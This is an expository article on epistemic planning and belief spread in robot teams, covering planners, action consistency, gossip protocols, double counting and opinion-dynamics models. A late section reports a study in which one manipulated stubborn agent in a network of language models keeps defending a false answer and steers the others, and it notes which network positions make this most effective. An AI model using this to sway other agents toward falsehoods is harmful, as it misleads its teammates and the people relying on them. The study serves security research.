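Until recently, researchers could not easily compare epistemic planners, because many used their own input language and some had none. Burigana and Fabiano's language, EPDDL, covers all of dynamic epistemic logic. A modeller can also define a library of action types, such as public announcements or private observations, so that developers can specify which types their planner supports.

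In EPDDL, the modeller can define types of observer and a condition for each. The program checks these conditions once for the current state, not separately in each world. A simple two-event description of the collapse would therefore repeat the hidden-camera error of the original mA*, unless the modeller added the third event by hand.

The first International Epistemic Planning Competition, held in Dublin in summer 2026, used EPDDL. Its rules ranked planners by how many tasks they solved correctly, then by how many they could handle, and then by speed and memory. DEPTH, a planner that uses dynamic epistemic logic and a heuristic search, came second, according to LISV's *DEPTH récompensé lors de la première International Epistemic Planning Competition (IEPC 2026)*.

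A heuristic estimates which states are closest to the goal, so that the planner can try those first. *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025) gets these estimates from a graph neural network, which suits possible-worlds models because it takes graphs as input and these models are graphs of worlds and links. A good heuristic can help the planner find an existing plan much sooner, but it cannot make an undecidable problem decidable.

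### What each approach gives up

All the logical approaches in the table can represent a false belief about the world. In the probabilistic approaches, the equivalent is a high probability assigned to something untrue.

| Approach | Depth of beliefs about beliefs | Can a belief turn into doubt? | Can an agent correct a false belief? | Trust and lies | Cost | Who plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
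| Dynamic epistemic logic | unlimited | yes | only with an added revision method | yes, if the modeller describes them | undecidable | outside planner or one agent |
| mA*, 2024 version | unlimited | yes | only with an extension | only with an extension | models can grow with each action | outside planner |
| Translation into classical planning | fixed limit | yes | yes | yes | grows exponentially with depth | one agent |
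| Higher-order belief change | unlimited, but without general common belief | yes | yes | yes, if the modeller writes the effects | PSPACE-hard reasoning within the search | outside planner |
| Justified perspectives | no limit set in advance | no | yes | not built in | computes beliefs only when needed | outside planner |
| True and mere belief | two | no | yes | no messages | PSPACE-complete | outside planner |
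| Decentralised POMDP | not explicit | yes | yes, by Bayes' rule | noise, but no hostile teammates | NEXP-complete for limited steps | outside planner |
| Interactive POMDP | fixed limit | yes | yes, unless it gave the truth zero probability | yes | grows exponentially with depth | each agent |

The approaches that handle false beliefs efficiently exclude something else, such as deeply nested beliefs, statements with "or", doubt or messages. For the rescue robots, a depth limit of two is often acceptable, because Carrier's mistakes are usually about what Medic believes, not about much deeper levels. Common belief is an exception because it involves every level at once, but Hu and colleagues have extended justified perspectives to cover it. Excluding messages would be a greater loss, because the team coordinates by radio.

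An outside planner also needs a source for its initial model. If it relies on Scout's 9:30 report, it will mark the world with an open bridge as the actual one. Any of the logical planners could then send Carrier and Medic north, even if it represents everyone's beliefs about each other perfectly.

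## Joint plans made on false or differing beliefs

Suppose the bridge has collapsed but Scout reports that it is open. If Carrier and Medic both believe the report, they drive north together, and their plan fails even though they are well coordinated. The team needs better information about the bridge. If only Carrier believes the report, Carrier drives north and Medic drives south, so each carries out its half of a different joint plan. In this case, the teammates need better information about one another.

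### When it pays to drive north

Say that driving north together pays 10 if the bridge is open and −10 if it is closed. Driving south together through the tunnel pays 6 either way, and splitting up pays 0. If p is the probability that the bridge is open, the expected payoff of going north together is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This is more than 6 when p is above 0.8. Suppose each robot picks the joint plan that looks best to it and assumes that the other will do the same:

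| Carrier's p | Medic's p | What they do | Payoff if open | Payoff if closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | Carrier north, Medic south | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | both north | 10 | −10 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | both north | 10 | −10 |

Robots with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.7 split up because their beliefs lie on opposite sides of the threshold. Carrier goes north and Medic goes south, each expecting the other to come along. Carrier expects 8 and Medic expects 6, but they get 0. If Carrier had known what Medic believed, it would have gone south too, since going north alone is worth nothing. Differing beliefs therefore split the team only when at least one robot doesn't know about the difference.

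Robots with beliefs of 0.95 and 0.85 expect different payoffs (9 and 7), but they coordinate perfectly. So do robots that share a belief of 0.95, which they may hold because both heard Scout's report or because repetition made it look better supported than it was. If the bridge is closed, they do worse than the robots that split up. Getting a team to agree therefore doesn't always improve the result. If Medic had deferred to Carrier in the first row, the team would have lost 10.

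### Checking for agreement without sharing everything

Kundu and colleagues call two robots *action-consistent* if they select the same joint action, whatever value each of them puts on it. Robots with differing beliefs can be action-consistent, so they may not need to exchange all their data. The difficulty is that a robot has to establish this without knowing what the other has seen. An algorithm called VerifyAC does it in three steps, here from Carrier's side:

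1. Carrier works out which joint plan is best according to its own data.
2. Carrier goes through every observation Medic might have made, and works out which joint plan Medic would prefer after each.
3. Carrier goes through every observation that it might itself have made, as far as Medic can tell, and works out which joint plan Medic would expect it to prefer after each.

If the answer is the same plan every time, Carrier follows that plan without sending anything. Otherwise, a second algorithm, EnforceAC, has the robots send observations and repeat the check until it succeeds.

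Suppose both robots start at 0.92, and each takes one private reading of the bridge with a sensor that is right two times out of three. By Bayes' rule, a robot that reads "open" moves to 0.96 and one that reads "closed" moves to 0.85. Both values are above 0.8, so all three steps favour north and the robots can stay silent. If they had started at 0.82, the two values would be 0.90 and 0.69. If Carrier then read "open", it would want to go north, but Medic may have read "closed" and want to go south, so the check fails and they exchange readings. If Medic read "closed", the two readings cancel out, both robots return to 0.82, and both go north.

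The third step matters when one robot has better information than the other. Suppose the robots start at 0.92 again, but Carrier's sensor is right nine times out of ten. Carrier reads "open" and raises its estimate to 0.99. Medic will prefer north whatever it has read, so the first two steps agree. But Medic doesn't know what Carrier read. If Carrier had read "closed", its estimate would be 0.56 and it would prefer south, so Medic cannot count on Carrier going north. Carrier discovers this in step 3 and sends its reading. Medic doesn't have to ask for the reading, because it knows Carrier is running the same check.

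A fourth step would add nothing, because each robot's beliefs depend only on the data both robots share and on its own readings. Answering any deeper question, such as what Carrier thinks Medic thinks Carrier expects of Medic, would mean checking the same two lists of possible readings again.

### What the proofs cover

Kundu and colleagues prove that if the check succeeds, both robots choose the same joint plan. They also prove that the check in EnforceAC always succeeds after a finite number of messages, because in the worst case the robots send each other everything. The chosen plan is the best one according to each robot's belief at that time. A fixed rule such as "always go south" would also guarantee agreement, but it would ignore what the robots believe.

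The check is cautious, so robots sometimes communicate when they don't need to. Robots that start at 0.82 and both read "open" would have gone north together anyway, but they still exchange messages because neither can be sure the other will go north.

Kundu and colleagues prove their results for two robots and leave larger teams to future work. They assume that messages arrive instantly and without noise, and that the robots know each other's past actions and how each other's sensors work. In effect they also assume honesty, since the receiver treats a reported observation as one the sender really made. If a false report from Scout put Carrier and Medic at 0.92, the check succeeds at once and guarantees that they will drive to the fallen bridge together.

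The check also takes more computation the longer the robots go without communicating. With two possible readings per time step, after ten steps there are 1,024 possible sequences of readings to consider for each robot.

### How often the robots disagreed

A relaxed version, R-VerifyAC, accepts some risk in order to send fewer messages. It lets a robot go ahead if its preferred plan is the most likely choice in steps 2 and 3, or if the probability of that plan being chosen exceeds a threshold. For the robots that start at 0.82, the probability of reading "open" is about 0.61. Carrier reads "open" and goes ahead with north, the most likely choice. Medic reads "closed" and prefers south, which has a probability of 0.39. With a threshold of 0.7, Medic has to communicate and the robots resolve their disagreement, but with a threshold of 0.3, Medic drives south without sending a message.

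Kundu and colleagues simulated two robots searching a grid for victims over 200 time steps, with sensors that were wrong a quarter of the time. The ranges below cover the averages for three starting beliefs.

| Method | Messages | Steps with disagreement | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 400 | 0 | 1.2–1.4 seconds |
| EnforceAC | 238–250 | 0 | 13–18 seconds |
| Relaxed version, threshold 0.1 | 167–175 | 0–2 | 53–409 seconds |
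| Share nothing | 0 | 173–180 | 1.2–1.3 seconds |

EnforceAC avoided every disagreement with about 40 percent fewer messages. Kundu and colleagues report a reduction of up to 60 percent, but EnforceAC came close to that only in runs where they blocked communication at some time steps. The guarantee no longer held under blocking. With 30 of the 200 steps blocked, robots using EnforceAC disagreed 16 times on average, compared with 21 times for robots that tried to share everything.

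The results on real data were weaker. Kundu and colleagues tested only the relaxed version, using camera data from wheeled robots that were mapping an indoor space. There are too many possible camera images to check them all, so each robot sampled some of the observations the other might have made. In 30 runs with a threshold of 0.8, the robots averaged 15.5 rounds of communication, compared with 24 when they shared everything. But they still disagreed in 24 percent of planning sessions, compared with 38 percent when they shared nothing. Disagreement was completely absent only in a simulated grid, where a robot could list everything its teammate might have seen.

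### Agreeing on a plan that the pooled data would reject

Action consistency can also leave useful evidence unshared. Suppose both robots start with a belief of 0.92 and read "closed". Each robot's belief drops to 0.85 and it still prefers north, so the check succeeds and neither mentions its reading. If they had pooled the two readings, both beliefs would have dropped to 0.74 and the robots would have gone south. In Alshehri and colleagues' communication model, agents report new observations that conflict with their current beliefs and would help their teammates. A similar rule might have prevented the team's mistake here, but it would also produce messages that often change nothing.

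Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman address this by having each robot choose the joint plan most likely to be best given everyone's data. To find it, the robot computes the best plan for each possible value of the data it is missing. If the chosen plan's probability of being best is below a threshold, the robot communicates. It also checks whether its teammate, reasoning in the same way, will choose the same plan. In the example, Carrier at 0.85 gives a probability of 0.62 that Medic read "open", in which case north would be best on the pooled data. With a threshold of 0.7, Carrier would communicate instead of driving north.

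They compared the methods in 75 simulated runs of a fire-detection task on a four-by-four grid, where a score closer to zero means less remaining uncertainty about the fires. Robots that sent no messages disagreed in half of their planning sessions and scored −7.57 when judged on the pooled data. The relaxed method of Kundu and colleagues halved the disagreements, but its score was nearly the same, at −7.55. The new method had as many disagreements and sent as few messages, yet scored −7.45, close to the −7.44 of robots that shared everything. These differences are small next to the variation between runs, which was about 0.4 to 0.5, so they are only modest evidence that agreement by itself does little to improve performance. Pooling also cannot help when all the team's data are misleading.

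### Why a lossy channel rules out common knowledge

EnforceAC needs messages that always arrive. The classic argument about what happens without them is the coordinated attack problem, which *Common knowledge revisited* traces to Gray in 1978. Two generals can win only if they attack at the same time, and they communicate by messengers whom the enemy may capture. For the robots, suppose that Carrier and Medic are waiting at camp, that neither may ever enter the tunnel without the other, and that the radio may lose any message. The argument uses *common knowledge*, which is defined like common belief but with "knows" in place of "believes". It runs as follows:

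1. Neither robot ever sets off alone, and if no messages arrive, neither sets off at all.
2. Whenever the robots set off, it is common knowledge that they are doing so. A robot knows when it is setting off, and by the first premise it can conclude that the other is too. This holds in every situation that either robot considers possible, so each also knows that the other knows, and so on.
3. Messages that may get lost cannot create this common knowledge. Suppose Medic's acknowledgement is the last message to arrive. Medic cannot tell whether it arrived, so anything that is common knowledge now would also be common knowledge if it had been lost. The same reasoning applies to the message before it, and so on back to the situation where no message arrived.
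4. In that situation neither robot sets off, so it cannot be common knowledge that they are setting off.

The robots therefore never set off, however many messages get through. Halpern and Moses proved the second premise in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* (1990), and also proved that common knowledge is not always attainable. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* attributes the problem to coordination requiring common knowledge that some channels cannot provide.

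The argument doesn't apply to VerifyAC when its check succeeds, because the robots then don't need a message. They already have common knowledge of their starting belief, sensors and decision rule, which is enough to determine the plan. When the check fails, EnforceAC depends on reliable messages, which is why blocked links brought the disagreements back.

The first premise is also stricter than many teams need. In the payoff example, going south alone has a payoff of 0, so a failed attempt is not disastrous. Suppose the radio loses one message in ten, independently of the others. Carrier could send "south at ten" three times and then go regardless. Medic would hear at least one copy with probability 0.999, and the expected payoff would be 5.99. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but not very good odds. Repeating "north at ten" would get that message through just as reliably.

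### Acting on common belief

A team can also settle for common belief. Hu and colleagues have a rule that agents keep believing what they last saw, and their group justified-perspective model extends it to groups. Their planner first works out Carrier's and Medic's versions of the morning. It then works out each robot's version within each of these, and repeats this in rounds until no new versions appear. Something is a common belief if it is true at the end of every remaining version. In the worst case the number of rounds grows exponentially, but in their tests it averaged between 1.65 and 3.5.

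Suppose Carrier looks at the bridge at 9:00 and Medic looks at 9:10. Each sees the other looking, and both find the bridge open. They don't have common knowledge that it is open, because it could have changed between the two looks. But neither has seen any sign of a change, so the bridge ends up open in every sequence of events they consider plausible. The robots therefore have a common belief that it is open, and both can drive north without exchanging a message.

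If the bridge collapses at 9:20 and no one sees it, Carrier and Medic keep their common belief about the bridge, which is now false. They are still right about each other, so they coordinate flawlessly, but they lose 10 because the bridge is down.

Suppose the bridge collapses at 9:05, after Carrier looks at it but before Medic does. Carrier saw an open bridge and believes that Medic then saw one too. Medic sees a fallen bridge. In the model, an agent that has no earlier observation fills the gap with the first value it sees, so Medic assumes that Carrier also saw a fallen bridge. Carrier believes it is common belief that the bridge is open, while Medic believes it is common belief that the bridge is down. They split up, each sure that it knows what its teammate believes. Hu and colleagues gave their planner the goal of making two agents hold opposite views about what the group commonly believes,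 and it found a four-step plan.

Lies can divide a larger team in the same way. In another test domain, four agents can share a secret truthfully or lie about it. The planner found a three-step plan after which one agent believes that all four commonly believe a falsehood, while the other three commonly believe the truth. After a four-step plan, one pair commonly believes that the whole group accepts the falsehood, and the other pair commonly believes the truth. If these agents were planning a route, each pair could agree on a different one, and the misled pair would see no reason to check with the others.

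Hu and colleagues also define a pooled belief for the group, which uses the most recent observation of each fact by any member. If the bridge fell at 9:05, the pooled belief is correct, because Medic saw the bridge after it fell. If it fell at 9:20, the pooled belief is the same false one both robots already had.

### Coordinating without an agreement

*Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* (Engesser, Bolander and colleagues, 2017) shows how agents can pursue a shared goal without agreeing on a plan beforehand. In the paper's example, Anne is going on vacation and wants to let her friend Bob use her apartment. She could put the key under the doormat, and Bob could take it and open the door. These actions would get Bob into the apartment, but he does not know where the key is, so Anne cannot expect him to look there. If she also calls to tell him where it is,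 he can work out the rest himself.

A plan is *implicitly coordinated* if the agent who takes the first step knows that the step is possible, and knows that it leads to a situation where the agent responsible for the next step knows the same about that step, and so on until the goal. Once the key is under the mat, the condition for the rest of Anne's plan, up to Bob having the key, is

K_Anne ((call)) K_Bob ((take)) h

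Here K_Anne means "Anne knows that", ((call)) means "the call is possible and leads to a situation where", and h means that Bob has the key. The planner checks each step from the viewpoint of the agent who must take it.

Information can flow in the other direction too. In *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017), a father calls a post office employee and says he wants to pick up a birthday present. He doesn't ask where it is, but the employee now knows his goal and can plan to tell him where the present is.

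Implicit coordination requires much less knowledge than the generals need. The agents act one after another, so Anne only has to know that Bob will know where the key is. If the phone line were unreliable, one confirmation from Bob would tell her that he knows, while no number of confirmations would be enough for the generals.

However, the condition is about knowledge, and the framework uses S5 logic, in which agents can never be wrong. If we replace "knows" with "believes", a plan can meet the condition and still fail. Suppose a neighbour takes the key after the call. Anne and Bob both believe the plan will work, but Bob finds nothing under the mat. Or suppose Anne leaves a voicemail and wrongly believes Bob has heard it. The key is under the mat, but Bob never looks for it. The employee could make a similar mistake by assuming the father already knows where the present is and saying nothing.

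Even agents with only true beliefs can get in each other's way, because each makes its own plan and nothing determines who acts first. Engesser and colleagues warn that agents may choose incompatible plans, replan when they notice, and end up in a *livelock*, where they keep acting without getting closer to the goal. If there were two equally good tunnels, for example, Carrier might head for one and Medic for the other, and each might then switch to join its teammate. Kundu and colleagues break such ties with a rule that both robots know. The rule applies only when a robot considers two plans equally good, so it cannot help if Carrier believes one tunnel has flooded and Medic does not.

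## How a false belief travels when agents repeat each other

Medic believed the bridge was open because Carrier said so, and Carrier's only evidence was Scout's report. Relaying lets a report reach robots that the original sender can't contact. But it can also spread a mistake to the whole team and make one observation look like several.

### The gossip problem

Mathematicians have studied relaying since the 1970s as the *gossip problem*. Each agent starts with one piece of information, called its "secret". In each call, two agents share all the secrets they have, including those they heard from others. The problem is to find the smallest number of calls needed for every agent to learn every secret. For n agents, where n is at least four, the answer is 2n − 4.

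Suppose the rescue team gains a fourth robot, Digger, and Scout's secret is the state of the bridge. *Dynamic Gossip* (van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, 2018) gives a sequence of four calls after which every robot knows every secret: Scout calls Carrier, Medic calls Digger, Scout calls Medic, and Carrier calls Digger. Digger learns about the bridge from Carrier, without talking to Scout. Larger teams avoid more calls. Twenty robots need 36, compared with 190 if every pair had to talk.

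The minimum number of calls applies when a central planner schedules them. *Epistemic Protocols for Distributed Gossiping* (Apt, Grossi and van der Hoek, 2016) instead lets each agent decide whom to call based on what it knows. Under one simple rule, an agent calls only agents whose secrets it doesn't have yet.

These results are based on the assumption that every secret arrives intact. If noise turns "down" into "open" in the first of the four calls, Carrier gets the wrong value and passes it to Digger, while Medic gets the right one from Scout. Each robot has received only one report about the bridge, so none notices a problem. Carrier and Digger go north while Scout and Medic go south.

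### Correcting one garbled call

Cignarale and colleagues show how agents can find and correct such an error by themselves, provided they know that at most one error occurs in the whole run. Suppose that Scout has seen the fallen bridge and talks to Carrier three times:

1. In the first call, noise flips the value and Carrier receives "open".
2. In the second call, Carrier receives "down". It now has both values, so it knows there has been an error, but not in which call.
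3. The third call must be faultless, because the only possible error has already happened. Carrier receives "down" again and discards "open".

If the first two calls had agreed, Carrier would not have needed a third, since two errors are impossible. Once Carrier finds the error, it also knows that all its other values are correct.

Carrier can even learn the truth without calling Scout, if two reports reach it by separate routes. Add a fifth robot, Drone. Scout calls Digger, which calls Drone. Scout then calls Medic, which calls Carrier. Drone also calls Carrier, which has then heard "down" from both Medic and Drone. Drone doesn't have Medic's secret, so its report cannot have come through Medic. Medic and Drone cannot both have heard it from Digger either, because Digger would have given the second one it called the first one's secret. A single error could not have corrupted both reports,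 so Carrier knows that the bridge is down.

Cignarale and colleagues prove that all agents eventually know every correct value if every pair keeps calling. A team that stops too early can be left with false beliefs. Suppose Carrier receives the garbled "open" and tells Medic, Medic tells Digger, and Digger calls Carrier. Carrier then calls Scout twice and corrects its belief. All four robots now have a value for every secret, and none has conflicting values. A team that stops as soon as everyone's list is complete would stop here, with Medic and Digger still believing that the bridge is open.

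Reliability therefore requires extra calls. Four calls are enough to spread four secrets. With 12 calls, every pair of robots can talk twice. If no error occurs, each robot then knows that all the values are correct and that they all have them.

The method also needs every call to get through, any two agents to be able to talk, and all agents to share a clock. Cignarale and colleagues expect it to extend to cases with at most f errors, where an agent would need f + 1 matching independent reports, and up to 2f + 1 calls to get them. But if each call has some probability of failing, as on a real radio link, more calls can make an agent such as Carrier more confident, but never certain.

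### Faulty agents that nobody notices

An agent can also be the source of the error. *Dealing with Unreliable Agents in Dynamic Gossip* (Van den Berg and Gattinger, 2020) studies agents that sometimes give the wrong value of their own secret, as a robot with a faulty sensor might, but pass on other agents' secrets correctly. Any agent that receives both values of a secret concludes that the secret's owner is unreliable. An agent that always gives the wrong value is never caught, because it looks the same as a reliable agent with the opposite secret.

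Suppose each robot calls only robots whose secrets it doesn't have. Scout tells Carrier that the bridge is open and Medic that it is down. If Carrier and Medic then call each other, they find out that Scout is unreliable. But if they called each other before either spoke to Scout, the rule forbids a second call, and neither learns that the other got a different answer. Van den Berg and Gattinger prove that this rule can always fail in this way when the unreliable agents start without anyone else's phone number.

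Barring a suspect robot from making calls can make matters worse by hiding contradictions in what it says. In one of their examples, adapted here, Medic has the numbers of Carrier and Scout, who have no numbers. Medic calls Scout and hears "open". Scout gets Carrier's number during this call, then calls Carrier and says "down". When Medic calls Carrier, they discover that Scout's two reports contradict each other. If Scout may not make calls, no permitted sequence of calls exposes the contradiction.

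It is safer to block Scout only after another robot has caught it. That robot can then pass on both values, which warns the others. But blocking can still cut off an honest robot whose only contact is Scout.

### One report counted three times

Cignarale and colleagues also consider agents that remember only their latest call with each teammate. Suppose Carrier receives a garbled "open" from Scout and passes it to Medic and Digger, who both later call back. Carrier now has "open" from all three teammates, but only because Medic and Digger are repeating what Carrier told them.

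A robot that works with probabilities can make the same mistake even if every message is honest and arrives intact. Under Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies its odds that the bridge is open by a number for the strength of the evidence. Suppose the odds start even, and Scout's report is three times more likely if the bridge is open than if it is closed. The odds should become 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. If the report arrives three times and the robot treats the copies as independent evidence, it multiplies by three each time and gets odds of 27 to 1, a probability of about 0.96.

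*Double counting* also makes the error harder to correct. An independent report of equal strength that the bridge is closed divides the odds by three:

| Evidence so far | Scout's report counted once | Three copies counted as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Scout's report | 3 to 1 (0.75) | 27 to 1 (0.96) |
| Scout's report and the contrary report | 1 to 1 (0.5) | 9 to 1 (0.9) |

In the earlier payoff example, the robots should go north only if the probability is above 0.8. Both inflated values are above this threshold, and both correct values are below it. After the contrary report, the robots expect a payoff of 8 from the bridge. The bridge's real expected payoff is 0, while the tunnel would give them 6.

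Two robots are enough to produce this error. Suppose Carrier has 3-to-1 odds from Scout's report and Medic has no evidence. They take turns sending their current odds, and the receiver multiplies its own odds by the odds it receives. Medic's odds become 3 to 1, then Carrier's become 9 to 1, then Medic's become 27 to 1. One more message raises Carrier's odds to 243 to 1, a probability of 0.996, although nobody has looked at the bridge again.

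### Keeping track of what is shared

Engineers who combine data from several sensors, known as *sensor fusion*, have two main remedies. The more exact one is to keep track of which information the robots share. They can label each observation with its observer and time, and count each label only once. If they exchange only odds, they can divide out the shared part:

combined odds = Carrier's odds × Medic's odds / odds from shared evidence

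If both robots have 3-to-1 odds from Scout's report, the result is 3 × 3 / 3 = 3, as it should be. If Medic also has an independent reading worth 3 to 1, its odds are 9 to 1 and the result is 3 × 9 / 3 = 9.

A robot can do this with a record of what it has exchanged with each neighbour, as long as only one path connects any two robots. If there are several paths, Scout's report may reach Medic through both Carrier and Digger, and Medic's separate records of its exchanges with them won't show the overlap. The messages then need to include more of their history.

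*Robustness of Epistemic Gossip Protocols Against Data Loss* (Kobayashi and Hasebe, 2025) uses a suitable record, called a memory tree, which lists the calls through which each secret has passed. The paper uses memory trees to detect agents that have lost their data, but they would also show Carrier that Medic's "open" originally came from Carrier. Memory trees can grow quickly, because each call joins two trees and can double the amount to store. Storing identical branches only once reduces this, but the history still grows with every call. Robots also have to record their sources honestly, since a robot that leaves out its source can make a repeated claim look like a new observation.

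### Combining estimates when the overlap is unknown

The other remedy, *covariance intersection*, needs no history. Julier and Uhlmann introduced it in 1997. Suppose Carrier and Medic each estimate where a survivor is. Each sends its estimate x and a covariance matrix P, which describes how large its errors tend to be in each direction. They combine the two like this:

P⁻¹ = ωP_C⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P_M⁻¹

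x = P(ωP_C⁻¹x_C + (1 − ω)P_M⁻¹x_M)

C stands for Carrier and M for Medic. The weight ω is between 0 and 1, and the robots usually choose it to minimize the combined uncertainty. If neither robot understates its own uncertainty, the combined estimate doesn't either, however much their data overlap. The usual formula for independent estimates leaves out the weights and so counts both estimates in full.

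Covariance intersection wastes information when the robots' estimates really are independent. Suppose Carrier's estimate has a variance of 1 square metre from east to west and 4 from north to south, and Medic's has the reverse. The formula for independent estimates gives a variance of 0.8 in each direction, while covariance intersection gives 1.6. If the robots are estimating a single number, such as the depth of the river, covariance intersection keeps only the more precise estimate.

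For a yes-or-no question, the robots can apply the same idea by raising one robot's odds to the power ω and the other's to the power 1 − ω, then multiplying. Two copies of a 3-to-1 report then give 3 to 1 for any ω. But two *independent* 3-to-1 reports also give 3 to 1, when the correct odds are 9 to 1. The robots would stay at 0.75 and take the tunnel, although the evidence justifies 0.9, at which the bridge has the higher expected payoff.

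Neither remedy helps if Scout's original observation was wrong. They only stop the team from becoming more confident in it than one observation warrants.

### Information cascades

A false belief can also spread among agents that count all their evidence correctly. In an *information cascade*, described in 1992 by Banerjee and by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, agents choose one after another. Each sees what its predecessors chose, but not what they observed.

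Suppose the bridge is down, and a line of robots must each announce whether they think it is open. Each has a private reading that is right three times out of four. A robot multiplies the odds from its own reading and from every earlier reading it can infer, then announces the more likely answer. If the odds are even, it follows its own reading.

Suppose the first two robots misread the bridge and announce "open". The third robot can infer their readings, which together give odds of 9 to 1 that the bridge is open. Its own reading is "down", which reduces the odds to 3 to 1, so it also announces "open". The fourth robot realises the third would have said "open" whatever its reading, so it learns nothing from that announcement and is in the same position as the third. Every later robot also says "open", even if all their readings are "down".

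With these numbers, the robots in the line settle on the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, however long the line is. If 100 robots had shared their readings and chosen the majority answer, they would almost never have been wrong.

The readings of a few early robots decide the outcome, and later readings have no effect. More connections can hurt. If the first ten robots had announced their answers without hearing each other, the eleventh could have used ten independent readings. A team can avoid the problem by sending readings instead of conclusions. A robot with a much better sensor can also break the cascade, because the announcements never give odds of more than 9 to 1.

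### Averaging beliefs

In other models, agents hear each other repeatedly and adjust their beliefs a little each time. The simplest is the DeGroot model, from 1974. In each round, agent i replaces its belief bᵢ with a weighted average of everyone's:

bᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ bⱼ(t)

Here bᵢ could be the probability that agent i assigns to the bridge being open. The weight wᵢⱼ is how much i listens to j, and each agent's weights add up to one. If every agent can influence every other, at least indirectly, and each gives some weight to its own belief, they all end up with the same weighted average of their starting beliefs, in which more influential agents count for more.

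*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) calculates these weights for a star network, where a central agent, the hub, talks to all the others and they talk only to it. Suppose Carrier is the hub for ten teammates, and each round every robot keeps half of its current belief and takes the other half from what it hears. By the paper's formula, Carrier's starting belief makes up half of the final consensus. If Carrier listens to its teammates equally, each of them contributes a twentieth, so a mistake by Carrier shifts the consensus ten times as far as the same mistake by a teammate. If all eleven robots listened to each other equally, each would contribute one eleventh.

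Averaging also double-counts beliefs, because Carrier's starting belief keeps coming back to it through its teammates. But this repetition only changes how much each starting belief counts. It can't make the team more confident than its most confident member was at the start, so a team whose members start at 0.75 or below won't reach 0.96. Averaging also prevents the team from becoming more confident when it should, as when two robots each reach 0.75 from independent evidence.

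### One agent that won't change its mind

The Friedkin-Johnsen model, from 1990, adds stubbornness. In the version that Abedini and colleagues use, the update rule is

bᵢ(t + 1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)[αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)]

where sᵢ is the belief that agent i started with and γᵢ is how firmly it holds on to it. The number αᵢ is how much weight it gives to its current belief compared with what it hears. If γᵢ is zero for everyone, the rule reduces to DeGroot averaging.

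Abedini and colleagues use the model to study what happens when someone manipulates one agent in a network of language models. The manipulated agent keeps defending a false answer through the normal channels, without hacking the other agents or changing their instructions. *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), a September press release from idw, presents the work to a general audience.

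If all the other agents are willing to give up their starting beliefs, one agent that never changes its belief will eventually bring them to share it. Suppose Scout's belief that the bridge is open stays at 1, while Carrier's and Medic's start at 0.2. Each round, Carrier and Medic each average their own belief with the mean of the other two robots' beliefs. Their beliefs rise to 0.4, 0.55, 0.66, 0.75 and then 0.81. After five rounds, they are above the threshold and drive north, although they have received no new evidence.

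If the others keep some attachment to their starting beliefs, the stubborn agent pulls them only part of the way toward its own belief, and how far depends on its position. The table applies the paper's formulas to six agents, one stubborn and five ordinary. The ordinary agents have γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, and those that can hear several others give them equal weight. The share is the weight of the stubborn agent's belief in the final average across all six agents.

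| Position of the stubborn agent | Share with six agents | Share as the team grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 72% | 67% |
| Member of a fully connected network | 40% | 0% |
| Edge of a star | 29% | 0% |

Abedini and colleagues prove that this order holds for any network of at least three agents, as long as the ordinary agents are partly open to influence and give the stubborn agent the same weight in each position where they have a choice. A stubborn agent has less influence in a larger team unless it is the hub. A stubborn agent at the edge of a star must first persuade the hub, which also listens to everyone else.

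In tests with six language models, the attacker succeeded most often as the hub, less often in a fully connected network and least often at the edge, as the theory predicts. The equation explained 85 to 98 percent of the variation in the agents' stated beliefs, depending on the model and task. This is a fairly lenient test, because the researchers fitted the equation to the same conversations. When they fitted it only up to round 7 and predicted rounds 8 to 10, it still explained 77 to 97 percent, but beliefs have often nearly settled by then, which makes them easier to predict.

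A designer may not know exactly who will talk to whom, but may know how likely each link is. Wang, Xing and Johansson (2024) show in *On final opinions of the Friedkin-Johnsen model over random graphs* that these probabilities are enough to predict the final beliefs closely in large random networks, provided the stubborn agents are well connected to the others.

Making every agent more stubborn would protect the team from manipulation, but would also make it harder to reach agreement or correct an honest mistake. The model doesn't represent who is right, so a Scout has the same effect whether it is hostile, keeps repeating an outdated observation, or correctly insists that the bridge is down.

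Unlike the averaging models, the gossip protocol of Cignarale and colleagues distinguishes between an agent's own secret and everyone else's. Each agent refuses to change the value of its own secret, whatever it hears, but can revise the values it holds for the others. Carrier can therefore get the true value from Scout even after the rest of the team has started repeating the false one. This works only if Scout's own value is right, so a robot with an outdated observation should look at the bridge again before insisting on its value.

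## What a message proves when the sender may be faulty

A *Byzantine* agent may deviate from its instructions in any way. It can stay silent, invent reports, or tell Carrier that the bridge is open and Medic that it is down. It need not be hostile, because a damaged memory chip can cause the same behavior. Engineers usually assume that at most f of a team's n members are faulty, without knowing which ones.

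### How many faulty members a team can tolerate

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease describe generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, the lieutenants. A solution must meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants follow the same order.
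- If the commander is loyal, they follow the order the commander sent.

With unsigned messages, a solution exists only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, so a team needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors. With signatures that nobody can forge, a solution exists for any number of traitors. Both results assume that messages arrive intact and that receivers know who sent them.

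A team of three therefore cannot tolerate even one traitor without signatures. Lecture notes from Imperial College London explain why with two cases. Here, Scout chooses the route, and Carrier and Medic tell each other what Scout said:

| Case | Faulty robot | Scout tells Carrier | Scout tells Medic | Medic tells Carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Medic | "south" | "south" | "Scout said north" |
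| B | Scout | "south" | "north" | "Scout said north" |

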